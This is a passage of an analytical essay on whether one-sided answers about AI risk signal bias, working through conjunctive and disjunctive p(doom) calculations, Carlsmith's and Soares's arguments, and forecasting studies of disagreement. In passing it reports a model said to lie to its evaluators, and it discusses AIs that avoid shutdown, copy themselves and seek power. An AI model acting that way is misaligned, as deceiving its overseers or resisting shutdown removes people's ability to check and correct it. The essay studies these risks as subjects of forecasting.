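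Employees who own shares have a financial reason to want these models on sale, and anonymous sources cannot win public admiration by speaking out. The report also appeared within about a week of Anthropic's stock market debut, when bad news was especially unwelcome. But worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter than contented ones, so we can't tell from the report how common the worry is. Calling a model too powerful to release could also serve as advertising, though saying that it lies to the people checking it would not.

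Neither company denied the problem in its response. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The second statement was inconvenient for Anthropic, because a company could still use its best model for research and to build products without releasing it.

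Six days later, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is nearly half its lead. Lotz also reports that after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable.

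A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might be "safety-washing". Anthropic might have finished the first stage of training some models and needed its computers for the next stage anyway. Protecting a model from theft is also good business. If a sincere company would announce such a delay 60% of the time, and a company that cared only about profit would do so 20% of the time, the announcement should triple the odds that Anthropic is sincere. But if the profit-seeking company had been planning a break anyway, and would announce it 50% of the time, the odds should rise by only a fifth.

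Another commenter thought an employee would probably expose a fake delay. The evaluators inside Anthropic could also check whether the company had changed its training schedule for safety reasons, although Karpf would want to know who was paying them.

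## When a conclusion requires every answer to agree

Critics of pessimists, optimists and AI companies all look for answers that agree with one another. But some conclusions can only be reached by people whose answers agree, so we can infer very little about those people from the agreement. Everyone with a driving licence has passed both a theory test and a road test, and nobody finds this suspicious, because a licence requires passing both.

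An argument for catastrophe can work the same way. In a conjunctive argument, the conclusion holds only if all of several claims are true. Suppose AI will cause a catastrophe only if all six pessimistic answers are correct. The chance that they are all correct can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so anyone with a p(doom) above 50% must think each of the six is more than 50% likely. A critic who already knows that someone's p(doom) is that high learns nothing new from finding that all six of their answers are pessimistic.

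An optimist's answers don't all have to agree, because someone can accept five of the claims, reject the sixth and still think a catastrophe unlikely. In the coin-toss calculation, 63 of the 64 possible sets of answers make a person an optimist, and only one of those 63 is optimistic throughout. Six optimistic answers are therefore still surprising from someone we already know to be an optimist, and with the earlier figures the likelihood ratio is still about 38. The ratio is 1 for six pessimistic answers from a known pessimist, because every pessimist has to give them, biased or not.

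This does not clear pessimists of bias. In the earlier example, 91% of the people with six pessimistic answers were biased, and under a conjunctive argument those are the people with a high p(doom). A critic who hears a high p(doom) can be 91% sure that the person is biased, and should still be 91% sure after hearing the six answers. Counting the p(doom) and the answers as two pieces of evidence would be a mistake.

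If safety requires several things to go right, the positions reverse. The argument for catastrophe is then disjunctive, meaning that its conclusion holds if any one of several claims is true. Suppose any one of six failures would cause a catastrophe. An optimist has to be confident of avoiding all six, while a pessimist needs to expect only one. A pessimist who expects all six claims more than the conclusion requires.

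The selection effect explains only the answers that a conclusion needs. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, notes that the main argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book does not depend on takeoff speed. It does not depend on AI arriving soon either. MIRI gives a fairly gloomy answer to both questions, and the selection effect can't explain those answers. Still, two coin tosses both land heads a quarter of the time, so two gloomy answers are not much of a coincidence.

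### How sure a person has to be of each claim

In a conjunctive argument with six claims, a p(doom) above 50% requires the claims to have an average probability of at least 89%, because 0.89 to the sixth power is about 0.5. With six independent ways to fail, a p(doom) below 10% requires their average probability to be less than about 1.7%. The table gives the probability each claim must have if all six are equally likely.

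| Overall p(doom) | Each claim, if catastrophe requires all six | Each failure, if any one of six is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 46% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 68% | 1.7% |
| 20% | 76% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 89% | 11% |
| 90% | 98% | 32% |
| 99.99% | 99.998% | 78% |

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects several estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, says 10–20%, Elon Musk has said about 20%, and Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10–25%. If they all had in mind an argument that requires six claims to be true, they would think each claim about 70–80% likely. They would then give the pessimistic answer to every question on a questionnaire about those claims, even though they think humanity will probably be fine.

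The safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put the risk of catastrophe from AI at 99.99%. In a conjunctive argument with six claims, he would need to be 99.998% sure of each one, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that sure of a forecast about governments. If any one of six failures is enough, he needs only 78% for each. His estimate could be far too high in either case, but it looks much less strange if the argument is disjunctive.

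Hinton also said that anyone who gives such a number, presumably including himself, is guessing wildly from gut feeling. Someone who starts from a gut feeling of 90% and then finds answers to match will give the same six answers as someone who worked out each answer and multiplied. Heninger's suspicion that people work backwards from p(doom) therefore needs other evidence, such as a record of whether the number or the answers came first.

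### Carlsmith's six steps and Soares's list

The best-known conjunctive argument comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's April 2021 report on the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. *AI Probability Trees* lists his six claims and the probability he gave each, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that outperforms the best humans at advanced tasks, makes plans and understands the world well | 65% |
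| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Building an aligned system is much harder than building one that only seems aligned | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Four of them are pessimistic (above 50%), so a low p(doom) did not require him to be optimistic on every question.

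In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10%, and he no longer fully endorses the original figures. Small increases in each probability are enough to produce a change like that. Six probabilities of 61% multiply to about 5%, and six of 68% to about 10%. Progress in AI could account for most of the increase by itself, because if the first two claims became certain and the other four probabilities stayed the same, the result would be just under 10%. It could not go higher unless the other four also changed. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's figures for those four could therefore learn that superhuman AI was arriving next year and still think a catastrophe unlikely.

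Soares thought this approach started from the wrong end. People kept telling him that they couldn't understand his confidence, since so many things would have to go wrong. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), he answered that survival is the narrow target, and listed what would have to go right:

- The state of the world has to allow someone to use AI to prevent a disaster. A leading organisation needs a workable plan and enough time, and governments must not get in the way.
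- Researchers have to solve alignment well enough, which includes noticing every lethal problem early.
- The organisation that builds AGI has to tell real solutions from fake ones, heed warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

Soares splits these into about fifteen narrower conditions and puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. If the three broad conditions were independent and equally likely, each would only have to be less than 46% likely, which is close to even odds, for ruin to be that probable. A conjunctive argument with six such claims would need each to be about 98% likely to support its conclusion with 90% confidence.

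He expected the objection that his conditions are correlated and agreed with it, because a civilisation that can solve one problem is more likely to solve the others. He also accepted that a very good technical solution might make up for poor coordination. Listing more problems therefore cannot push the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, so his 90% depends more on that judgement than on the length of the list. His main evidence for it is how badly the US government handled COVID, including a ban on private testing.

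### What a disjunctive argument takes for granted

Violet Hour thinks the disjunctive case itself depends on a conjunction. Violet Hour rephrased a point from Soares's review of Carlsmith's report as a disjunctive argument that humanity will be dead by 2070 if any one of three things is true: there are fewer than 20 years to prepare for AGI, alignment is not "pretty easy", or the research culture is not competent about alignment.

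This works only if each of the three is enough on its own. Suppose that alignment is pretty easy and competent researchers are working on it, but they have only nineteen years. Violet Hour was not 90% confident of doom in that case. Anyone who was would need further assumptions that are themselves in dispute, for example that future AIs will almost certainly not care whether people survive and will grab as much influence as they can.

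The pessimist in the exchange called the 20 years a red herring, because there might be only two years left or even fewer. This version of the argument is easier to defend, since two years could well be too short even for an easy problem. But it covers fewer cases, and the pessimist has to argue that AGI is two years away. That is easier to argue in late 2026, when the AI Futures Project expects AI to surpass the best human researchers in 2027, than it was at the time of the exchange.

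A commenter on Soares's post found another hidden assumption, that a misaligned AI would succeed in defeating humanity. Bensinger replied that human intelligence is a low bar. He said that in the board game Go, only a year passed between a program's first win against a professional and a professional's last win against the best program. He may be right, but the assumption still belongs in the calculation. If a misaligned AI had a 60% chance of defeating humanity, ruin from misaligned AI could be at most 60% likely, however many ways alignment could fail.

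Violet Hour has also sketched a conjunctive argument with three premises, giving them rough probabilities of 98%, 7% and 83% and warning readers not to take the numbers seriously. Multiplying them gives about a 6% chance of extinction. Violet Hour accepts the first and third premises almost as firmly as a pessimist would, so the disagreement with pessimists is about the second.

### The multiple stage fallacy

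In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky advises people never to make conjunctive estimates. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%. By March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at about 74%, and Trump won the nomination.

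Yudkowsky thinks such estimates tend to come out too low for three reasons:

- People should judge each stage as if the earlier ones had already happened, and they rarely adjust enough when they only imagine being surprised. In Carlsmith's argument, judging whether AI will disempower humanity means picturing a world where it has already done a trillion dollars of damage.
- There may be other routes to the outcome. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that Trump won so many delegates that there was no fight at the convention, so he never had to pass Silver's final stage.
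- People avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. A sceptic who wants a low number has a reason to add more.

Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that he had made each probability conditional on the earlier stages going well, though he agreed that this is hard to do properly. He had wanted cryonics to work, and before he started he had fixed the probability at which he would sign up, so it is hard to accuse him of steering towards the answer he liked. Kaufman also pointed out that businesses use the same method to predict how many people will complete all the steps to become customers, and that it does much better than guessing the total. He wanted many more examples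 before anyone called the method a fallacy.

In a recent dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's own book, Harms quotes a review by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who considered five ways to avoid catastrophe. The blogger gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training aligns them, 70% that better methods align them if ordinary training fails, 60% that near misses lead people to shut the AIs down, and 20% that the AIs could not defeat humanity. Together, these leave a 2.6% chance of catastrophe. This estimate is very low even though the blogger is pessimistic about two of the five, accepting that people will probably build such AIs and that the AIs could probably win.

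Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple stage fallacy and claimed to have avoided it by conditioning each stage on the failure of the others. Harms argues that this was not enough because the five stages leave out other routes to disaster, such as people gradually losing their place to AI. They also leave out deliberate misuse, which Bentham's Bulldog estimated separately at 8%. If Harms is right, the total is too low even if all five figures are correct.

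Harms also shows how easily the method can produce the opposite result. To survive the next hundred years, humanity has to survive each one of them. If someone who knows nothing about 2093 gives humanity a reasonable-sounding 99% chance of surviving that year, and does the same for every other year, the chance of disaster over the hundred years comes to 63%.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* makes this point in general terms. If a person lists many ways to fail and slightly overestimates the chance of each, their estimate of the overall chance of failure will be far too high. With twenty independent ways to fail at 5% each, the chance of at least one is 64%. At 1% each it is 18%, and few people can tell a 1% risk from a 5% risk by thinking about it. The post adds that people seldom do this calculation and usually just say that the case for something is disjunctive,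 which leaves no figures to check.

### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, combine a list of ways to survive with a conjunctive calculation. They describe four ways in which humanity might survive for thousands of years:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
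- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

These four layers are like slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, and AI destroys humanity only if it gets through all of them. Someone who gives each layer a 10% chance of working, assuming the earlier ones have failed, gets a p(doom) of about 66%. A 50% chance for each layer gives 6.25%, and a 90% chance gives 0.01%. The most optimistic person here considers each layer nine times as likely to work as the most pessimistic does, but their estimates of doom differ by a factor of 6,561.

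Cappelen and colleagues want to move the burden of proof to optimists, who would have to explain how humanity survives instead of just criticizing disaster scenarios. But under their calculation, pessimists have more to prove. A p(doom) above 50% requires the four layers to have an average chance of working below 16%, so a pessimist has to doubt every layer, while an optimist can rely on just one.

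The paper argues that optimists are nevertheless "forced to adopt quite strong attitudes". Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment and oversight together a 75% chance to keep p(doom) below 5%. These high-sounding figures follow from giving each plateau about 55% and alignment and oversight 50% each. The paper's case against the separate layers is a better reason for alarm. It includes the points that a ban would have to last for thousands of years and that even a small risk of oversight failing would build up over that time.

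Optimists who want to speed AI up have a much harder time justifying a low p(doom). They generally expect AI to become extremely powerful and think that a ban would be harmful or impossible, so they can't rely on either plateau to lower their estimate. To keep p(doom) below 5%, they need to give both alignment and oversight about a 78% chance of success. Their conclusion requires confidence in both, so a critic should not be surprised to find it, but can still ask whether they have good grounds for it.

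### Why the choice of framing matters

The same question applies to pessimists. The selection effect explains why someone with an extreme view gives answers that all agree, but it doesn't make those answers more likely to all be right. If a catastrophe really requires six separate things to go wrong, a high p(doom) is unlikely to be right unless the evidence for all six is strong.

It also leaves open why a person divided the subject one way and not another. Listing what must go wrong tends to produce lower estimates of doom than listing what must go right, so a person could pick the list that suits them. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* criticizes Carlsmith's report for asking how the world might avoid a catastrophe instead of how it might reach a state where one is extremely unlikely, which the review says may bias readers towards low numbers. Sempere would give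 some weight to this explanation and some to the possibility that the danger really does depend on several steps.

The length of the list matters too. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Liam Robins (2026) uses eleven claims from the podcaster Liron Shapira, who says that anyone who doesn't believe in doom must accept at least one. A p(doom) above 50% would therefore mean rejecting all eleven, with an average confidence of at least 94%. Robins thinks three of the claims were never plausible, including that AI won't be a physical threat. Adding claims that few people believe makes a pessimist's answers look more uniform without changing the pessimist's views.

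Robins's estimate rose from 3.38% to 17.42% in about a year, mostly because he changed his method. The figure he got from the eleven claims rose only from 37.5% to 42.2%. In 2025 he cut that figure to less than a tenth of its value to allow for other considerations, such as the low estimates of successful forecasters. In 2026 he decided that most of these adjustments were mistakes.

Using both framings is one way to check whether either has too much influence on the estimate. The probability of catastrophe and the probability of avoiding it must add up to 100%. Suppose a person multiplies the steps to disaster and gets 5%, then multiplies the conditions for safety and gets 10%. These add up to only 15%, so at least one of the lists has left something out or has the wrong figures. Averaging the two resulting p(doom) estimates, 5% and 90%, would give about 48%, but that figure would depend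 more on how much weight each list got than on any of the six questions.

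## When the agreement has a common cause

The main objection to the charge of suspicious convergence is that the six questions about AI are linked, so honest answers to them should often fall on the same side. Similarly, someone who learns that a summer was unusually dry will expect low rivers, poor harvests and forest fires, and nobody would find this suspicious, because the drought explains all three. Kokotajlo raised this objection in his reply to Heninger, and optimists can raise it too.

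### Three kinds of link

The answer to one question can support an answer to another. Someone who expects a sudden leap in what AI can do, for example, should be less confident that warnings will come in time.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) found links like this in guests' arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast, where many AI researchers have appeared. They used language models to extract each guest's reasoning from 493 episodes, pair optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones, and list the points on which each pair conflicted. They called a disagreement "derivative" if settling another one would make it disappear, and a "root" if it would remain.

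One pair was Yampolskiy and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning who thinks the risks are overstated. They disagreed on seven points. Four depended on a fifth, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and the other two were about whether people could recover from a catastrophic failure.

Pairs that conflicted had an average of 2.6 disagreements, 1.7 of which were roots. Links between disagreements therefore seem common, but a single root often doesn't explain all of a pair's disagreements. These figures depend on how the language models classified the arguments, and each argument covered only part of what a guest believed.

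A single fact about AI can also affect several answers. Suppose AI can go far beyond human ability. An AI that has caught up with people still has plenty of room to improve, so a leap is easier to imagine. Alignment is harder, because people have to check the work of something that understands it much better than they do. A failure is also worse, because a much cleverer AI is harder to contain. If AI instead levels off slightly above the best human experts, there is more reason for hope on all three questions.

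Koçak and colleagues suggest that the underlying question is instead whether AI is a designed product that its makers can predict and control, or a process that will surprise them. This is their interpretation of the debate, based on their own sorting of the arguments, and not something they measured.

Finally, a belief about something other than AI can shape several answers. If you think institutions handle new technology badly, you will expect officials to ignore warnings, governments to fail to coordinate, and companies to skimp on alignment. Someone impressed by how safe air travel has become may expect the opposite on all three. Neither person has to be biased, since the history of other technologies is relevant evidence.

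### The calculation with linked questions

Suppose the evidence about how far AI can exceed human ability is evenly balanced. Half of all unbiased people conclude that AI can far exceed human ability, and they each have an 80% chance of giving the pessimistic answer to each of the six questions. The other half conclude that AI will level off near human ability, and their chance is 20%.

Overall, each pessimistic answer is still 50% likely. But the chance of giving all six is now the average of 0.8 to the sixth power (26%) and 0.2 to the sixth power (almost nothing), or about 13%, up from 1.6% when the questions were independent. About 105 of the 800 unbiased people will give six pessimistic answers, as will the same 120 biased people as before. Someone who gives those answers is therefore 53% likely to be biased, down from 91%, and the likelihood ratio falls from 38 to about 4.6. The same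 figures apply to six optimistic answers.

This doesn't require very strong links. Any two answers from the same unbiased person fall on the same side 68% of the time, compared with 50% for independent questions. The table shows the results for weaker and stronger links.

| Chance of each pessimistic answer, for people who think AI can go far / people who don't | How often two answers from one unbiased person agree | Unbiased people with six pessimistic answers, out of 800 | Chance that someone with six pessimistic answers is biased |
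|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% | 12.5 | 91% |
| 60% / 40% | 52% | 20 | 86% |
| 70% / 30% | 58% | 47 | 72% |
| 80% / 20% | 68% | 105 | 53% |
| 90% / 10% | 82% | 213 | 36% |

A critic who wants to use the 91% figure has to argue that the links are weak. Heninger's spot checks of machine learning researchers found no correlation, but they support this argument only weakly.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

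*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, Forecasting Research Institute, March 2024) is the best study of what separates the two sides. It does not address all six questions directly, but it covers similar topics. It describes an eight-week debate between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

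The groups hardly converged. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to government and public reactions to AI after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they still disagreed.

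This stubbornness also occurs outside AI. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents on a joint study reported changing their beliefs, and another 41% said it was complicated.

The participants' main task was to find short-term cruxes, questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AIs can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

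Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the effect on one fairly typical pair, whose estimates were 22.7 percentage points apart. If the answer were yes, the worried participant would become much more worried and the gap would grow to 30.3 points. If it were no, the gap would shrink to 19.2. Weighting the two gaps by the probabilities the pair gave each answer yields an expected gap of 21.5 points, about 5% smaller than before. No single short-term crux seemed able to explain more than about 5–10% of the disagreement.

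These percentages can't be added up to show that ten such cruxes would explain half the gap or more. An AI that can avoid being shut down is more likely in a world where AIs can also write and release other AIs, so the answers to those two questions would partly overlap. Rosenberg and colleagues did not measure the correlations between cruxes, so nobody knows how much all of them would explain together.

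The groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the worried group 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The sceptics also gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would have some very bad effect within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the sceptics put the chance of such an effect before 2100 at 7.6%, and the worried group put it at 35%. The sceptics' median estimate of when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045.

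Much of the disagreement therefore seems to be about how long AI will take to go from outperforming people at most work to having more power than they do. A view on this could influence several of the six answers at once.

General outlook also mattered. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted theories with many steps. The worried participants gave such theories more weight. They also pointed out that less intelligent species have often died out when a more intelligent one, such as humans, arrived. Each group mostly trusted its own experts. If leading alignment researchers became much less worried, the worried group would too, but the median sceptic's estimate would not change.

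Rosenberg and colleagues describe these differences in outlook but don't estimate how much of the gap the differences explain. The differences can't explain all of what the best short-term crux leaves unexplained, because other cruxes and disagreements about the years after 2030 must account for some of it. The researchers also chose participants for their opposing views, so the project does not show how many people hold each view.

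The results of an earlier tournament show how hard it is to tell which outlook is better. The sceptics were all among its 169 participants, who made forecasts in 2022 about threats to humanity. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes of the 38 questions that had been settled. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress AI made on four tests, while experts had given it 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. But across all subjects the two groups were almost equally accurate, and people who were more accurate in the short run did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-run risk.

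### Missing links and links that run the other way

Some pairs of questions have no obvious link. For example, the difficulty of alignment depends mainly on how AI systems learn, which has little bearing on whether governments can enforce an agreement. Suppose only four of the six answers depend on how far AI can exceed human ability, with the same 80% and 20% probabilities as before, and the other two are independent. An unbiased person would then give six pessimistic answers about 5% of the time, and a person who gives them is 74% likely to be biased.

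Other links make honest answers less uniform. Rapid progress might frighten governments into acting, as the three participants who became less worried after GPT-4 seem to have thought. So people who expect AI to far exceed human ability might be more hopeful about coordination than everyone else. If they had a 40% chance of being pessimistic about coordination and everyone else had a 60% chance, six pessimistic answers would occur 6.6% of the time, and the chance of bias would be 70%.

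People may even disagree about the direction of a link. Rosenberg and colleagues asked what it would mean for the risk if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten participants thought the risk would be higher, eight thought it lower, and four saw no difference. Some argued that such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, while others took it as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

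They also asked about the risk of extinction if AIs killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. One worried participant put it at 90% and another at 6%. When participants spent about ten minutes on the question, this scenario was one of the most alarming to the worried group, but when they spent about an hour, the median worried participant thought it would lower the risk, perhaps because such disasters would make people take AI seriously.

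Anyone who defends one-sided answers by pointing to links between them should therefore include the links that count against their side. A pessimist who says that a sudden leap would leave no time for warnings should also ask whether it would scare governments into stopping AI development. An optimist who says that slow progress leaves time to fix problems should also ask whether it gives people time to get used to those problems.

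### When one option might really be best for two aims

The two-aims form of the heuristic faces the same objection. *Convergence thesis between longtermism and neartermism* starts from Lewis's essay and offers ten "weak arguments" that it would not be surprising for the same projects to be best for both the far future and people alive today. It does not claim that they are. It uses "neartermism" for any view other than longtermism, which is roughly the view that the future could be so big that making it go well matters enormously.

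One argument is that the same danger may matter on both views. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated that humanity has about a one in six chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, or roughly 1 in 600 each year. If these catastrophes killed everyone, a person's yearly risk of dying in one would be about 30 times the risk of dying from malaria. In the comments, one reader pointed out that Ord's figure includes disasters that people could survive. Another doubted that catastrophes were preventable enough for this work to compete with malaria nets for someone who counts only present lives. People who hold the two views could therefore agree that the danger is important and still favour different donations.

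Another argument is that politicians rarely plan more than about two years ahead, so persuading them to look further could help people alive today as well as future generations. This short-term planning could be a common cause of the convergence. The author had seen this in British politics, where supporters of both views joined a campaign for longer-term planning. But the reader who doubted the case for preventing catastrophes objected that this argument did not show the two views would favour the same projects.

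These arguments give reasons why one project might serve both aims, whereas Oliver gave none for the opera. They make convergence less surprising, but they support the claim that the project is good for both aims better than the claim that it is best for both. The author admits that the case feels "a bit contrived" and that someone could probably make a similar list of arguments for the opposite view.

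The author and this reader then faced a small version of the many-questions problem. They had judged most of the ten arguments separately, and the author had consistently found them more persuasive than the reader had. The author wondered whether they disagreed about each argument or whether something else explained all their judgements, and guessed that it was experience. After seeing the two sets of priorities coincide for years, the author was more willing to believe they would again.

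### When the common cause is itself biased

If that guess was correct, the author's experience could be good evidence. But people who hope that two causes coincide may notice and remember the cases where they do. A common cause explains why a person's answers agree, but the person may still have accepted that cause because of bias.

Suppose a researcher is thrilled by the idea that AI could become far more capable than any human, because that would make her field the most important in history. She accepts the idea too easily, then reasons carefully from it to six pessimistic answers. Her bias directly affected only that one belief, which then changed all six answers. An optimist could make the same mistake by too easily accepting the comforting belief that progress is always gradual.

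This kind of bias is hard to detect from the outside. Suppose 200 people in a group of 1,000 are biased. If all of them and half of the other 800 think AI can go far beyond human ability, then 33% of the people who think so are biased, compared with 20% of the whole group. A critic who suspects this researcher of bias should therefore examine how she came to hold that one belief, because showing that her other answers agree with it adds little evidence of bias.

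The supposed common cause may also have formed after the beliefs it is meant to explain. Someone who already has four gloomy answers may, through coherence-based reasoning, come to believe that institutions are hopeless only because that belief fits those answers.

A real background belief about institutions should also affect a person's views on other subjects. In the 2022 tournament, people who gave higher estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every possible cause of extinction. A general belief about how well humanity copes with danger would produce this pattern, but so would a gloomy temperament. Neither would explain why the difference between experts and superforecasters was much larger for AI.

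### Counting one reason several times

People who say that their answers agree because of a common cause can't also treat each answer as a separate reason for their conclusion. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that each pessimistic answer she accepts would double the odds if it were independent evidence. Six independent answers would raise her estimate to 88%. If all six rest only on one claim about how far AI can go, the odds should double only once, raising her estimate to 18%. Real cases usually fall in between, because most answers also have some evidence of their own.

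The same problem affects the ten weak arguments for convergence. At least three of them depend on the idea that people can't plan or check results very far ahead, so those three together are weaker than three unrelated arguments would be.

Links between the answers also change the probability of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI can go far beyond human ability, and that each pessimistic answer is 80% likely to be correct if it can and 20% likely if it can't. The effect depends on whether catastrophe requires all the pessimistic answers to be correct (a conjunctive argument) or only one of them (a disjunctive argument).

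| What causes a catastrophe | Probability if the questions are independent | Probability if they are linked |
|---|---|---|
| All six pessimistic answers must be correct | 1.6% | 13% |
| Any one correct pessimistic answer is enough | 98% | 87% |

Because of the links, the six answers tend to be correct together, which helps a pessimist whose argument needs all six. But the ways to avoid failure also tend to succeed together, which weakens an argument that relies on there being many separate ways to fail. A pessimist who uses the links to answer a charge of bias should also account for them when calculating how likely failure is.

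Relying on a common cause also makes a view more fragile. In this example, a person who was certain that AI could go far beyond human ability would give a 26% chance that all six pessimistic answers were correct. If they learned that AI would level off near human ability, they would have to cut that chance to less than 0.01%. Optimists' views can be just as fragile. If AI improved in a sudden leap, LeCun would lose his argument with Yampolskiy about gradual progress and the four others that depended on it.

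## What suspicion justifies and how to check it

If Eleanor becomes sure that Oliver is biased and concludes from this that the opera must be a poor way to improve human welfare, she commits the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by where it came from instead of by the reasons for it. Oliver can want the opera to come out best and still have a sound argument that it does.

Lewis agrees, but he thinks Eleanor would also be wrong to ignore the bias. He gives the example of a friendly Christian apologist who explains why the balance of reasons clearly favours the existence of God. A listener could examine each of her arguments, find no mistake and still be misled, because the apologist chose which arguments to present and how much weight to give each. Lewis would discount her overall verdict even if he found the arguments persuasive.

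Suppose there are twenty good studies of whether small AI failures will come before catastrophic ones. A listener doesn't know whether they split evenly or fourteen to six in favour of the pessimists. A speaker describes six of them, and all six are pessimistic. If he picked them at random, getting six pessimistic studies is about 14 times as likely under the fourteen-to-six split as under the even one, so she has learned a lot. If he would have picked six pessimistic studies in either case, she has learned nothing about the split, even though she can trust his description of each study.

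### Discounting, checking and dismissing

A listener who suspects bias can give the person's word less weight, check the arguments herself, or stop listening to the person.

Giving a suspect belief less weight makes sense when a listener has little except the person's word, as with a p(doom) stated without reasons. How far to discount it depends on how likely the bias is and how much it would distort the answer. The listener in the earlier example, who raised her estimate from 30% to about 33% instead of 60% after hearing six pessimistic answers, discounted them heavily but not completely.

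When a speaker sets out the whole argument and the listener can follow it, she can check it directly, and the speaker's motives hardly matter. For example, a computer-checked proof is equally good whatever its author's motives. Few arguments about AI are that complete. A layperson may find no flaw in a clever partisan's case only because she is not good at finding flaws, so she should also read the best reply from the other side.

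Lewis thinks it is sometimes reasonable to dismiss a source without considering its arguments. The source may be so biased that the little a reader could learn from it is not worth the risk of misjudging how much to discount it. Or the reader may be short of time and able to find someone impartial. Both reasons apply to a salesman's leaflet about his own vacuum cleaner. They apply much less well to AI, because people with a stake often know things that nobody else does. Only employees of AI companies and a few invited evaluators have seen the most powerful unreleased models, and many of the people who have studied alignment for years belong to groups that worry about it. A reader who ignored both groups would be left mostly with people who know less.

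Even when Eleanor is fairly sure that Oliver is biased, Lewis usually advises her to keep talking to him. She may be wrong, and further conversation could reveal this. Other people may be listening, and talking may be her best chance of changing his mind. He may also tell her something useful about the opera, even if he exaggerates its importance.

Lewis also warns that Eleanor's suspicion depends partly on her own view that the opera does little for welfare. If she stops listening because of the suspicion, she protects that view from the person most likely to correct it. Pessimists and optimists about AI risk can easily do the same. A pessimist who distrusts uniformly optimistic people may stop reading them, and so never find out whether she was wrong about the evidence.

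Some people look biased because their role is to argue for one side. A reader of Lewis's essay who ran an anti-poverty organisation said she was deeply uncertain which cause was best, but that event organisers kept asking her to make the case for fighting poverty. An audience could easily mistake this for her own opinion. She added that people who always defend one position may gradually come to believe it.

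### Why the accusation is easy to return

Lewis imagines an exchange of accusations of bias. Eleanor says that Oliver favours the opera because he is involved with it, and Oliver replies that Eleanor opposes it because her idea of what is good is too narrow. Neither has addressed whether the opera improves welfare. Lewis adds that such exchanges soon become personal, for example when someone is told that they only care about climate change because they are sleeping with an ecologist.

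In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI companies amplifies any concern about AI, and that the step from this anxiety to extinction "feels very religious". He also remembers the safety debates of 2023 and 2024 as a cloud over open-source AI, so a pessimist could reply that people who care about open-source AI have their own reason to find the fears exaggerated. Both remarks may be accurate, but almost everyone who has studied AI risk has some motive that a critic could point to, so pointing to one does little to separate the people whose motives distorted their judgement from those whose motives did not.

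When both sides of a dispute have motives, one side can still be right, so the truth need not lie halfway between them. In the dispute over whether CFCs, gases once common in fridges and spray cans, were destroying the ozone layer, manufacturers had profits to protect and campaigners had a cause to promote, but the campaigners were right.

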